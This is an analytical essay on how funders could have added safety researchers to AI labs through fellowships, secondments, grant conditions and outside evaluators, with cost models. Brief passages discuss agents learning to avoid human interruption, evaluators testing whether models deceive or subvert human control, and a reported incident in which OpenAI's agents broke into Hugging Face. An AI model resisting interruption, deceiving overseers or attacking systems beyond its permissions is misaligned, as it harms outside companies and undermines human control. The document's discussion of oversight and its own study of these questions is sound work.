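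In November 2019 the fund gave Vojtěch Kovařík $43,000 to spend a year moving into AI safety, as EA Funds reported. He had done research in mathematics and game theory and had just finished an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Leike had also worked there before he joined DeepMind. University safety groups could give people their first experience of the field, and a grant could then pay for a longer period of work.

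Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, checked the outcomes of 23 of the fund's grants, worth $803,650, at least two years after they were made. He judged 11 to be as successful as expected or more so, and six to be disappointing or unsuccessful. He found very little about the other six. The review was quick and relied mostly on internet searches. It covered projects of every kind, including YouTube videos and a community centre in Moscow, and did not measure how many recipients were hired by a lab. Sempere noticed that people with experience of the work they proposed had done much better than the rest. If the same was true of safety research, the grants most likely to succeed went to people who needed the least retraining, some of whom might have found jobs without a grant.

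### Places inside the labs

OpenAI created its Fellows programme for people who wanted to become AI researchers but had no formal background in the field. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) offered up to six people a paid six-month apprenticeship. Fellows would spend two months studying and writing a research proposal, then four months carrying it out with an OpenAI researcher as mentor. OpenAI chose the Fellows, paid them about as much as a selective software internship in the San Francisco Bay Area, and gave priority to applicants who could stay on full-time.

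OpenAI hired all six fellows from the autumn 2018 class (OpenAI 2019) and "a number" of the six from the summer class before it, including Sam McCandlish, who later left around the same time as Amodei. But the programme was for AI research in general. The invitation listed robotics, generative models and systems with several interacting agents as possible topics, and did not mention safety.

OpenAI's Scholars programme was for people from groups underrepresented in science and engineering. In the programme's first year, OpenAI (2018) offered them $7,500 a month for three months to study deep learning. Each Scholar also got $25,000 in credits for Amazon's cloud computers and at least an hour a week with a mentor. The stipend and credits came to $47,500 per person. One selection criterion was whether the grant would help an applicant "achieve something you couldn't otherwise".

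OpenAI's (2018) call for applications to the second class did not include that criterion, but it added a guaranteed interview for a full-time job. By then OpenAI had hired some of the eight Scholars in the first class. The programme did produce some safety research later. In 2021, nine Scholars stayed for six months and explored topics that included AI safety and summarisation from human feedback.

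Students could also work at the labs as interns. OpenAI's 2019 internships lasted three months and were for people in the final year of a degree. DeepMind also took interns, including Adam Gleave, a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI who became a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2020, according to *Long-Term Future Fund September 2020 Grants*. The fund then had a manager who had seen firsthand what DeepMind expected of a young researcher.

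In April 2022 OpenAI replaced the Fellows and Scholars programmes with a Residency, which paid participants a full salary for six months and dropped most of the coursework.

Donors helped pay for OpenAI's programmes indirectly, through general support such as Open Philanthropy's grant, but OpenAI alone decided whom to train and in which subjects.

Chris Maddison, a 2018 Open Philanthropy fellow, came closest to being a donor-funded researcher in a lab. He was both a doctoral student at Oxford and a research scientist at DeepMind, where he had co-founded the AlphaGo project. He already had the DeepMind job when the fellowship began supporting his doctorate, so the grant did not add a researcher to the lab. His research was on general mathematical tools for machine learning.

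### Six weeks or six years

Someone could reach a safety-minded lab much faster without finishing a doctorate, as Daniel Ziegler did. He left a machine learning doctorate at Stanford, prepared for about six weeks, and became a research engineer at OpenAI. The doctorate might have taken him six years, according to 80,000 Hours. A six-year doctorate begun in autumn 2018 would have ended in 2024.

Ziegler practised the tasks he expected to do in the job. He listed 50 important papers on deep reinforcement learning, read one or two a day, and picked a few to reproduce. He sometimes spent 12 hours a day writing and correcting code until his results matched the papers'. Catherine Olsson, who had left a doctorate in computational neuroscience and worked at OpenAI before moving to Google Brain, wrote a guide for people who wanted to do the same. Both thought that others could follow their example.

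Six weeks at Open Philanthropy's stipend of $40,000 a year would have cost about $4,600, so the money for one average doctoral fellow could have paid for 52 such attempts. If just one in 20 had led to a job, a lab would have gained two or three engineers within a few months.

That estimate may make the short route look better than it was. Stanford had already admitted Ziegler to study machine learning, so he was far ahead of a typical applicant for retraining. 80,000 Hours was also interviewing him because his plan had worked. A grant adds nothing if the recipient has enough savings to live on for six weeks. Ziegler also had an offer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If he had gone there instead, OpenAI would have had one fewer engineer, but the number of people working on AI risk would have been the same.

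The short route also led to engineering jobs rather than research scientist jobs. Labs usually wanted a doctorate for research scientists but not for engineers. Leike told Wiblin and Harris about some exceptions, such as the Google Brain Residency, which gave experience similar to a doctorate, and people who left a doctorate midway to join an industry lab. A donor could pay for engineers to retrain in weeks or months, but training more of the research scientists DeepMind said it lacked took years.

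A retraining grant also had to end at the right time. In 2022 a machine learning researcher asked Rohin Shah of DeepMind when to apply for a job there. The researcher was three months into a six-month grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to move into AI safety, and planned to work alone until the final month, then apply to DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit safety laboratory in Berkeley.

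Shah first guessed that waiting three months would be better, because the researcher would be better prepared for the interviews, though the posts might be gone by then. After looking into it, he instead advised applying right away and asking for an interview in three months. The team expected no second hiring round in 2022, so waiting could have delayed the researcher by most of a year.

Even with this advice, a six-month grant was short. A researcher who interviewed as the money ran out and started the job three months later would have had no income in between. Extending the grant by three months, at $40,000 a year, would have cost $10,000. Habryka had seen the same problem in 2019, when he recommended $30,000 for a researcher who had recently left her job. He argued that without such support, people have to put short-term income ahead of learning and finding the right position.

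The fund's timetable was no more predictable than the labs'. In early 2019 it took applications for about a month, then received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 and reopened applications for another two weeks. Someone who wanted to retrain had to apply during a grant round first and a hiring round later.

### How many researchers would a fellowship have added?

A simple model separates the number of people a donor pays for from the number of researchers a lab gains:

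added researchers = people funded × share who qualify and join × share of those posts that would otherwise have stayed empty.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a donor spends $1 million on 20 training grants of $50,000 each. A quarter of the recipients pass a lab's interviews and join its safety team. If the lab has been short of candidates, perhaps 80 per cent of the posts they fill would otherwise have stayed empty:

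20 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 4 added researchers.

If management has fixed the number of posts and several good people apply for each, perhaps only 10 per cent would have stayed empty:

20 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Each added researcher costs $250,000 at the first lab and $2 million at the second. Both safety teams include five former grantees, so the number of grantees hired is a poor measure of how many researchers the funding added. The $2 million figure may be somewhat too pessimistic, because a lab with more applicants can choose better ones, and some of the people it turns away may do safety research elsewhere.

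Places inside a lab would probably have converted more people into staff, because the lab would have picked the fellows itself and watched them work for months. Assume that a six-month place costs $100,000, so that $1 million pays for ten. If half the fellows stay at a lab that is short of candidates, the result is the same as for the training grants:

10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4.

If all of them stayed, as all six of OpenAI's autumn 2018 Fellows did, the number would be eight. At a lab with a fixed number of permanent posts, the fellows would mostly displace other applicants, but they would still have done five researcher-years of temporary work, minus the time their mentors spent on them.

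The third factor has to describe the lab when the new researcher arrives. DeepMind seems to have been short of suitable people in 2018, when Open Philanthropy chose its first class of doctoral fellows, but it had plenty of applicants by 2022, when many of those fellows were finishing. A long training grant made during a real shortage can therefore produce its graduates after the shortage has eased.

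A short programme at OpenAI would have avoided this problem. Six-month stipends for six safety Fellows, at the Scholars' rate of $7,500 a month, would have cost $270,000, less than 1 per cent of the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave the lab. Amodei and Christiano could hardly have mentored six beginners in 2017, but they might have managed one each.

### The safety fellowships of 2025 and 2026

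Labs now run safety fellowships, and the results give some idea of how many fellows become staff. Anthropic planned to start its programme in March 2025 with 10 to 15 fellows, who would do safety research for six months, mentored by its staff but not officially employed by the company. By autumn 2026 more than 200 people had taken part, and placements now last four months. Anthropic said that over 65 per cent had published work from their fellowship. Over 35 per cent of past fellows had taken full-time safety jobs at Anthropic, and many others had found safety work at other organisations.

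An Anthropic fellowship costs about $127,000 per fellow for four months. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports a computing budget of $15,000 a month on top of the stipend. If 35 per cent of fellows join the staff, each hire costs roughly $360,000, without counting the mentors' time. If Anthropic would have hired half of those people through ordinary applications, each added researcher costs about $720,000.

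Anthropic controls the programme. It selects the fellows, and its researchers propose projects for them to choose from and develop. It can also change what the places are for. By September 2026 the tracks included reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Work on either subject can help make AI more capable, so an outside funder that paid for places at a lab without restricting their subject could end up supporting such work.

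A fellowship with a lab doesn't always include access to the lab's systems. University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* notes that fellows mainly use open models and public APIs. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship that would provide a stipend, mentors and computing support, but not access to its internal systems. The first group started in September 2026 and finishes in February 2027, so it has no results yet.

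An outside organisation can run a fellowship if fellows need a lab's mentors more than its computers. MATS, a research and education nonprofit, runs one with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* describes a ten-week programme that pays $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing, or about $30,000 a fellow before housing, meals and travel. An outside funder could have paid for something similar in 2018 if enough people at the labs had had time to mentor.

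That is one reason why Anthropic's results apply only partly to 2018. Even if only 100 of its 200 fellows had finished, a 35 per cent hiring rate would mean 35 hires, more than the estimated 15 to 30 people on both labs' safety teams at the start of 2021. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had enough experienced safety researchers in 2018 to train a group that large. Fellows today can also do useful experiments on powerful models from outside a lab, which outsiders could not do in 2018.

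The other difficulty is that Anthropic pays for its own programme and presumably wants the people it trains. Its conversion rate doesn't show whether a lab would have accepted fellows it had not planned to pay for. OpenAI's Fellows programme is closer in time and shows that in 2018 the lab was willing to train beginners and hire a whole class of them for general AI research. A donor would have had to persuade OpenAI to reserve some of those places for safety.

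## Could researchers employed elsewhere have been seconded to the labs?

A donor could have paid a university researcher's salary during a secondment to OpenAI or DeepMind. A search found no record of such a secondment to either lab's safety team before 2022, though university researchers wrote papers with lab staff and some people held posts at both a university and a lab.

The labs could pay visitors themselves, as OpenAI did with Pieter Abbeel during his leave from Berkeley. The main benefit of donor funding would have been independence, because the visitor would have answered to an employer other than the lab. The degree of independence would have depended on the terms of the agreement.

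### What the agreement has to settle

Suppose a university researcher had joined OpenAI's Reflection team for 2020 to study how reward models fail. If OpenAI had chosen the topic, it would have gained another researcher and had good reason to accept the arrangement, but the visitor would effectively have been a temporary employee. Letting the visitor choose would have meant giving computing power and staff time to a project OpenAI might not want. The two sides could have compromised by agreeing on a written plan in advance and letting the visitor decide how to carry it out.

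Ownership of a visitor's work can be awkward because universities and companies both usually claim what their staff invent. OpenAI would have wanted to use the visitor's code without asking a university for permission. But if OpenAI owned everything, the visitor might have been unable to continue the project back at the university. The lab could instead have owned whatever the visitor added to its systems, while the university kept the right to use the results in research.

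Seconded researchers would have to keep a lab's secrets after their placements ended. Someone who had seen how OpenAI trained GPT-3 would still know it after returning to a department that also worked with DeepMind. A promise to keep everything secret would reassure the lab most, but the researcher would then hardly know what they could discuss with students. A short list of protected subjects, such as customer data and the design of unreleased models, is easier to follow.

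The right to publish matters most to an academic, whose career depends on papers. A lab is well protected if it has 30 days to review a draft and remove trade secrets. If it can also refuse permission to publish, it can suppress embarrassing results, and knowing this may affect what the researcher chooses to study.

Whether a secondment is worthwhile depends on the researcher's access to the lab's code and models. OpenAI's customers could already query GPT-3, so a visitor would have needed to retrain the model or examine its internals to gain much. Such access makes leaks more likely and takes up the time of engineers who have to explain the code.

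Finally, a lab is unlikely to accept a placement it can't end. But if it can end the placement without notice, the visitor has a reason not to annoy it, whatever the publication clause allows. Requiring a month's notice with written reasons, and allowing immediate removal only for a breach of security, would give both sides some protection.

The length of the visit affects its value too. Take the earlier illustration, with one unit of useful work a year at a university and one and a half in a lab, and add three months for learning the lab's systems, during which the visitor produces nothing. Over *T* years, the net gain is

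1.5 × (*T* − 0.25) − *T* = 0.5*T* − 0.375.

A placement breaks even at nine months. A six-month placement loses an eighth of a unit, a one-year placement gains an eighth, and a two-year placement gains five eighths. These figures exclude the value of what the researcher teaches others after returning, which could be the largest benefit if the confidentiality terms allow the researcher to share it.

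### Joint papers and dual posts

Researchers could avoid most of these difficulties when their work did not depend on a lab's systems. The best-known example is *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper examines how to keep an AI system from learning to avoid human interruption.

Suppose a robot earns 6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 10 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains on half the days, and then an operator makes the robot come back in before it has fetched anything. If the robot learns from these interruptions, going outside appears to be worth only 5 points on average, so it stays indoors. The operator wanted to protect the robot from rain and didn't mean to discourage it from fetching boxes.

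Two standard learning algorithms behave differently here. Both estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the estimate toward a target:

Q-learning: *r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*)

Sarsa: *r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, while Sarsa uses *a*′, the action the system actually takes next, even if an operator forces it. If we ignore γ, Q-learning therefore still values the trip outside at 10 points, while Sarsa's estimate falls to 5. Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under certain conditions, Q-learning is already safely interruptible and a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

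The proof required no large model, unpublished code or access to a lab's offices, and the same was largely true of later work. At least four papers led by researchers at the institute in 2020 had co-authors from DeepMind. In one, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter showed that an agent guaranteed to find the best strategy must eventually try everything, and so falls into any lasting trap in its surroundings. The institute also had links with OpenAI. While at the institute, Chi Nguyen wrote an explanation of Paul Christiano's research plan, and Christiano commented on the text.

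When Wiblin and Harris interviewed Jan Leike in 2018, he was both a research scientist at DeepMind and a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute. This was closer to the reverse of a secondment, since he worked for the lab and kept a connection with the institute. The associateship did not add a researcher to DeepMind's safety team. A search found no published terms for it, so it is unclear whether it gave him any time for work that DeepMind did not direct.

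Leike also said that DeepMind and OpenAI were continuing the collaboration that had produced their 2017 paper on human feedback, and that he wanted the two labs to work together more closely. If DeepMind could share safety research with its main competitor, secrecy probably did not rule out hosting an academic.

Some researchers in other areas of AI held dual posts. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, was also a professor at University College London. When Google bought two Oxford start-ups for DeepMind in 2014, three professors from them kept joint appointments at Oxford. So DeepMind and British universities knew how to divide one person's time and inventions between them. But these posts were meant to bring leading AI researchers into DeepMind, which had its own reasons to pay for them.

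### Would a lab have borrowed a donor's engineers?

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit founded in 2017, used donations to hire engineers and assistants and lent them to university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI. A professor who needed a programmer for a few months could get one without creating a university post. By 2020 donors had also backed a foundation that gave similar support only to the Future of Humanity Institute.

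The service was valuable because universities hire slowly, pay engineers badly by industry standards and attach rules to research grants. All three problems were smaller at OpenAI and DeepMind. They could pay an engineer more than a charity could, and could probably offer a contract sooner than a university could.

Both labs wanted engineers, so either might have accepted a seconded one who met its usual standards, particularly if its managers had refused to approve another permanent post. But the lab would still have had to give an outsider access to its code, and it might well have preferred to hire that person, in which case the donor would have paid for a recruitment trial.

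A search found no sign that the initiative lent anyone to either lab. Its staff could have helped more easily from the university side. Suppose a Berkeley student and a DeepMind researcher wanted to test an idea on small models, but neither had time to write the software. A donor-paid engineer in Berkeley could have written it, and the university could have released the code. This would have allowed more joint work without a secondment, but only on questions that researchers could study with small or public models.

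### How other fields arrange research placements

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, runs Industry Fellowships that move researchers between universities and companies in either direction. A fellowship pays the researcher's basic salary for up to two years full-time or four years part-time, and the researcher keeps their original job. As a research company in London, DeepMind seems to have been the kind of host the scheme was designed for, so an academic who wanted to do safety research there might not have needed philanthropic funding.

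A part-time secondment would have suited a professor who could not leave doctoral students for two years. Someone working two days a week would have been less useful to DeepMind than a full-time researcher, because its experiments ran every day. But a senior academic needs little supervision and could have guided newcomers at a time when a shortage of experienced people limited how fast a safety team could grow.

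In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets university staff work in federal agencies for up to two years, which can be extended to four. The National Science Foundation uses it to bring in academics who help decide which research to fund. The university and the agency negotiate who pays, and both sign a written agreement with the academic. Either organisation can end the assignment early, but should normally give 30 days' notice. During the assignment, the academic must follow federal rules on conflicts of interest.

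The act does not cover placements in private companies, so OpenAI could not have used it but could have copied its terms. The act requires federal employees who go out on assignment to agree to return to government service for at least as long as the assignment lasted. A similar promise would have been especially useful, because without one, a university that seconded a researcher to OpenAI would have risked losing that researcher to a much higher salary, the same result as an ordinary hire.

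### Placements for oversight

A research visitor and the host usually both want a good result, so a lab manager who helps choose the visitor's project may improve the research. The same help would undermine an inspection, because an inspector has to be free to reach a conclusion that the host dislikes.

US nuclear plants show how far the terms can differ. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating site. They work for the commission, which publishes its inspection reports. The plant must give them office space and the same immediate access as its regular employees, subject to security and radiation rules. Inspectors can stay at one site for at most seven years, which limits how close they become to the people they inspect.

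Plant owners pay for most of this through compulsory fees. The inspectors remain independent because an owner who dislikes a report cannot stop paying or remove them. A lab that invites its own evaluators can do both. Donor funding prevents the lab from cutting off their pay, but the lab can still remove them.

### The embedded evaluators of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside it with about as much access as its employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. No earlier example was found of outsiders working inside frontier labs on the scale planned.

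Anthropic came close to keeping its promise with one organisation when it announced an agreement on 15 October with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures.

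Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can demand cuts in a few defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a cut without revealing the removed text. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR's researchers as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks.

The ban on disclosing model architecture could still hide a safety concern. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people could not read, that design would be both a safety concern and a trade secret. One of Reuters' sources said this overlap was a main point of dispute in the talks. Anthropic and OpenAI both at first sought significant control over what evaluators published, though Anthropic later became more flexible.

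Anthropic gave other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, whereas the pilots Anthropic discussed with nonprofits would use the nonprofits' own money. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a lab should assess it.

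Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out those who own shares in the lab. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on one client, but it has a commercial reason to keep that client happy. Evaluators at donor-funded nonprofits avoid this problem, and they are the nearest current equivalent to the seconded researchers whom philanthropists could have funded before 2022.

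On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had chosen METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. Its terms were narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. OpenAI chooses which employees the team may speak to. It can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.

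*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule on what Apollo can publish. If an engineer told an Apollo researcher that OpenAI had skipped a test, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. OpenAI may ask for cuts to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

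Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site, starting in early December, examining the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve each staff member. It pays for computing and equipment but not for the evaluators' work. The evaluators can see the written reasoning of at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about such models.

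That last restriction is serious because the public has no other way to examine an internal model. Transluce will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes about access there too. The board could therefore learn of a danger that the public would not hear about.

| Placement | Size and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
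| METR at Anthropic | 6 people, length not given | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No veto, and METR can dispute cuts |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not given | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | Selected models, training data and staff | OpenAI can request cuts, and remarks by staff need confirmation or independent proof |
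| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | A handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request cuts, and results on internal-only models are excluded |

METR's work at OpenAI focuses on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compared this to contract work. Goodfire's arrangement is much closer to a research placement than to oversight, so the lab's control over it matters less.

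Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's, so OpenAI had not yet delivered what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to employees outside the approved group. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

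Even generous access is of little use without enough time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones reports that they spent six days on site in total. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

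### What had changed since 2018

By 2026 the labs had reasons to admit outsiders that they had lacked in 2018. The Hugging Face attack had shown that a lab could lose control of its own systems and harm another company. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a White House accord in which they promised independent assessments. The accord was voluntary, but OpenAI cited it when it announced its evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI over safety at about the same time as that announcement. The lawsuit probably came too late to shape the terms, but it made outside scrutiny more useful to OpenAI, which had to defend its record.

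Governments had already established that outsiders could test models before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after public release, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports. Competition also helped, because OpenAI would have looked less responsible than Anthropic if it had refused to match Amodei's pledge.

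The supply of evaluators had also grown. METR began in 2022 as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI, and Apollo Research and Transluce were founded later. A donor who wanted to place a team of inspectors at DeepMind in 2018 would first have had to create one, in a field where experienced researchers were already scarce.

Holden Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board, was the closest thing to an embedded overseer in those years. His vote gave him more formal power than any of the 2026 evaluators have, but his role was not to examine models or training records.

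Research secondments would probably have been easier to arrange in 2018 than in 2026. The labs published more of their work and had fewer commercial secrets to protect, and DeepMind said it lacked suitable safety researchers. Secondments could have brought in academics who would not give up their university posts and so could not be recruited in the ordinary way. A donor would have had to find such an academic and a manager at the lab who wanted the help. The experiments were also small enough in 2018 that the academic could have done most of them outside the lab.

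## Would conditions attached to money have bound the labs?

A fellowship or secondment would have lasted only as long as the lab wanted it. A funder could instead have made safety work a condition of its money, so that the lab would still owe the work if its managers changed their minds. A search found no record of an outside funder before 2022 requiring OpenAI or DeepMind to employ a minimum number of safety researchers or spend a minimum amount on them. The evidence on whether such a condition would have held comes from promises about related matters, such as who would control DeepMind's technology and whether OpenAI would stay a nonprofit.

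### Five kinds of condition

| Condition | What it requires | Who could check it | What could follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earmark | The lab spends the grant only on safety | An accountant with the payroll and invoices | The funder demands its money back |
| Minimum budget or headcount | The lab's whole safety effort stays above a set level, whoever pays for it | An auditor with the lab's internal accounts and a definition of safety work | The funder withholds the next payment or sues |
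| Reserved compute | Safety researchers get a fixed share of the machines | The engineers who run the cluster, and the safety team itself | The lab owes the missing hours, if the contract says so |
| Payment in stages | The lab meets agreed targets before each payment | The funder, from whatever reports the contract requires | The funder stops paying |
| Board or investor rights | The funder gets a vote, a veto over certain decisions, or regular information | The director or investor, who relies on managers for the facts | A director can try to outvote the managers, and an investor can ask a court to enforce a veto |

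Labs could have evaded some of these conditions more easily than others. A lab could meet a required headcount by hiring the cheapest acceptable candidates or giving existing staff new titles, even if the funder got their names and asked them what they do. If the minimum were loosely worded, OpenAI could also have counted borderline teams such as Foresight. Reserved compute that arrives a year late is less useful to a team that has spent the year on something else, even if the lab eventually provides every hour it owed.

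Stopping payment is the simplest remedy, since the funder doesn't need a court. It works only while money is outstanding. Suppose a promise costs the lab $3 million a year to keep, and the funder has an even chance of noticing a breach. Write *R* for the amount still to be paid. A lab that thinks only about money keeps the promise when

0.5 × *R* > $3 million,

so the funder must be holding more than $6 million. On a $30 million grant in three equal yearly payments, the funder holds $20 million after the first payment, $10 million after the second and nothing after the third. The lab would keep its promise for two years and could drop it in the third. To prevent this, the funder could delay the last payment until the end of the grant or offer a renewal.

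The lab also has to believe the funder's threat to leave. A funder that leaves loses its access to the lab's leaders. Open Philanthropy valued that access more than what OpenAI did with its money, so its threat would have been unconvincing.

### How a lab can absorb an earmarked grant

Suppose a lab plans to spend $5 million of its own money on safety next year, and a donor gives it $3 million earmarked for safety. If the lab sticks to its plan, the safety budget rises to $8 million. But the lab could move $3 million of its own money to other research, leaving the safety budget at $5 million. The lab would have kept to the earmark, since an accountant would find every dollar of the grant in the safety team's payroll, but in effect the donor would have paid for the other research.

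Write *B* for what the lab had planned to spend on safety, *G* for the grant and *w* for what the lab withdraws. Then

safety budget = *B* + *G* − *w*

added safety spending = *G* − *w*.

The lab cannot withdraw more than it had planned to spend, so *w* is at most *B*. When the grant is larger than *B*, at least *G* − *B* must be new spending. A plain earmark could therefore have increased safety spending at OpenAI in 2017. At the illustrative $500,000 each, its two safety researchers cost about $1 million a year. A $3 million earmark would have forced at least $2 million of new spending, unless OpenAI was already planning a larger team. By 2022 its roughly 30 alignment researchers would have cost $15 million at the same rate, so OpenAI could have offset the whole grant by cutting its own spending on them by $3 million.

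A donor can close this gap with a clause that sets a minimum for the lab's own spending. The lab in the example would have to spend at least $5 million of its own to receive the $3 million. Some government grants contain a similar rule, usually called "maintenance of effort".

| Situation | Lab's own money | Grant | Safety budget | Added by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | $5 million | $0 | $5 million | |
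| Earmark, and the lab keeps to its plan | $5 million | $3 million | $8 million | $3 million |
| Earmark, and the lab withdraws $3 million | $2 million | $3 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Earmark, with the lab's own spending fixed at $5 million | $5 million | $3 million | $8 million | $3 million |
| The same clause, but the lab had planned to spend $7 million | $5 million | $3 million | $8 million | $1 million |

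The clause needs audited accounts because the donor must check the lab's own spending as well as the grant. A lab could cut $3 million from alignment research, relabel $3 million of work on content filters as safety, and report that its safety spending had not changed. The switch would not have shown up in OpenAI's public filings, which had no separate line for safety. An auditor would have needed a written definition of safety work, a list of the people doing it, and a record of how they divided their time.

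The last row of the table matters because no audit could establish what the lab would have spent without the grant. A lab that expects a clause based on that figure has a reason to understate its planned spending. The donor could use the previous year's actual spending instead, but both labs were growing so fast that this figure was soon out of date. A minimum equal to 5 per cent of DeepMind's expenses in 2016 would have been only 1.1 per cent of its expenses in 2019.

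A minimum set as a share of total spending would have kept up with this growth. It would also have been harder to get a lab to accept, because every purchase of computers for a large language model would have increased the amount the lab had to spend on safety.

### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders negotiated the most ambitious condition of the period while selling their company. Demis Hassabis spent much of 2013 settling terms with Google. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Senior barristers in London drafted it. Under the agreement, a panel called the Ethics Board would control the core technology if DeepMind ever created AGI.

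Hodson relied on unnamed sources. One, who knew about the transaction, thought the contract gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous technology. Another said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

On paper, this agreement was stronger than anything a donor obtained from either lab. Lawyers wrote it, and both sides signed it before the money changed hands. But it applied only to AGI, so Google could do as it liked with everything DeepMind built before AGI, and somebody would have had to decide when AGI had arrived. The terms and the members were also secret, so outsiders could not tell whether Google was keeping to the agreement.

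The Guardian had asked DeepMind for details of the board more than once. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended DeepMind's silence. He told the paper that the board was meant for long-term issues, so it was more important to set it up well than quickly. He said he could not think of another small group that had sold itself to a large company and created a mechanism to control how the buyer used its inventions.

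Google's treatment of DeepMind's health division was an early sign of how a promise made outside the agreement would fare. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran the division from 2016, wrote that it would never connect patient data to Google accounts, products or services. He also appointed a panel of outsiders to review the division's work. Hodson reports that one member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was mostly for show. Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, thought its freedom to speak publicly made it more radical than Bracken acknowledged.

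In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the division into its new Google Health unit, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said it would transfer contracts only with the hospitals' consent. The panel could criticise the decision but could not stop it.

DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating with Google for more independence, suggesting a partial spin-out or a legal structure like a nonprofit's. According to The Verge Today, they argued that no single company should control such powerful technology, and Google answered that more independence made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would now review DeepMind's work. It is unclear whether this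 board replaced the one in the 2014 agreement or existed beside it. Hodson's source named only the three founders as members of the original board, so it is also unclear whether Google's influence had grown.

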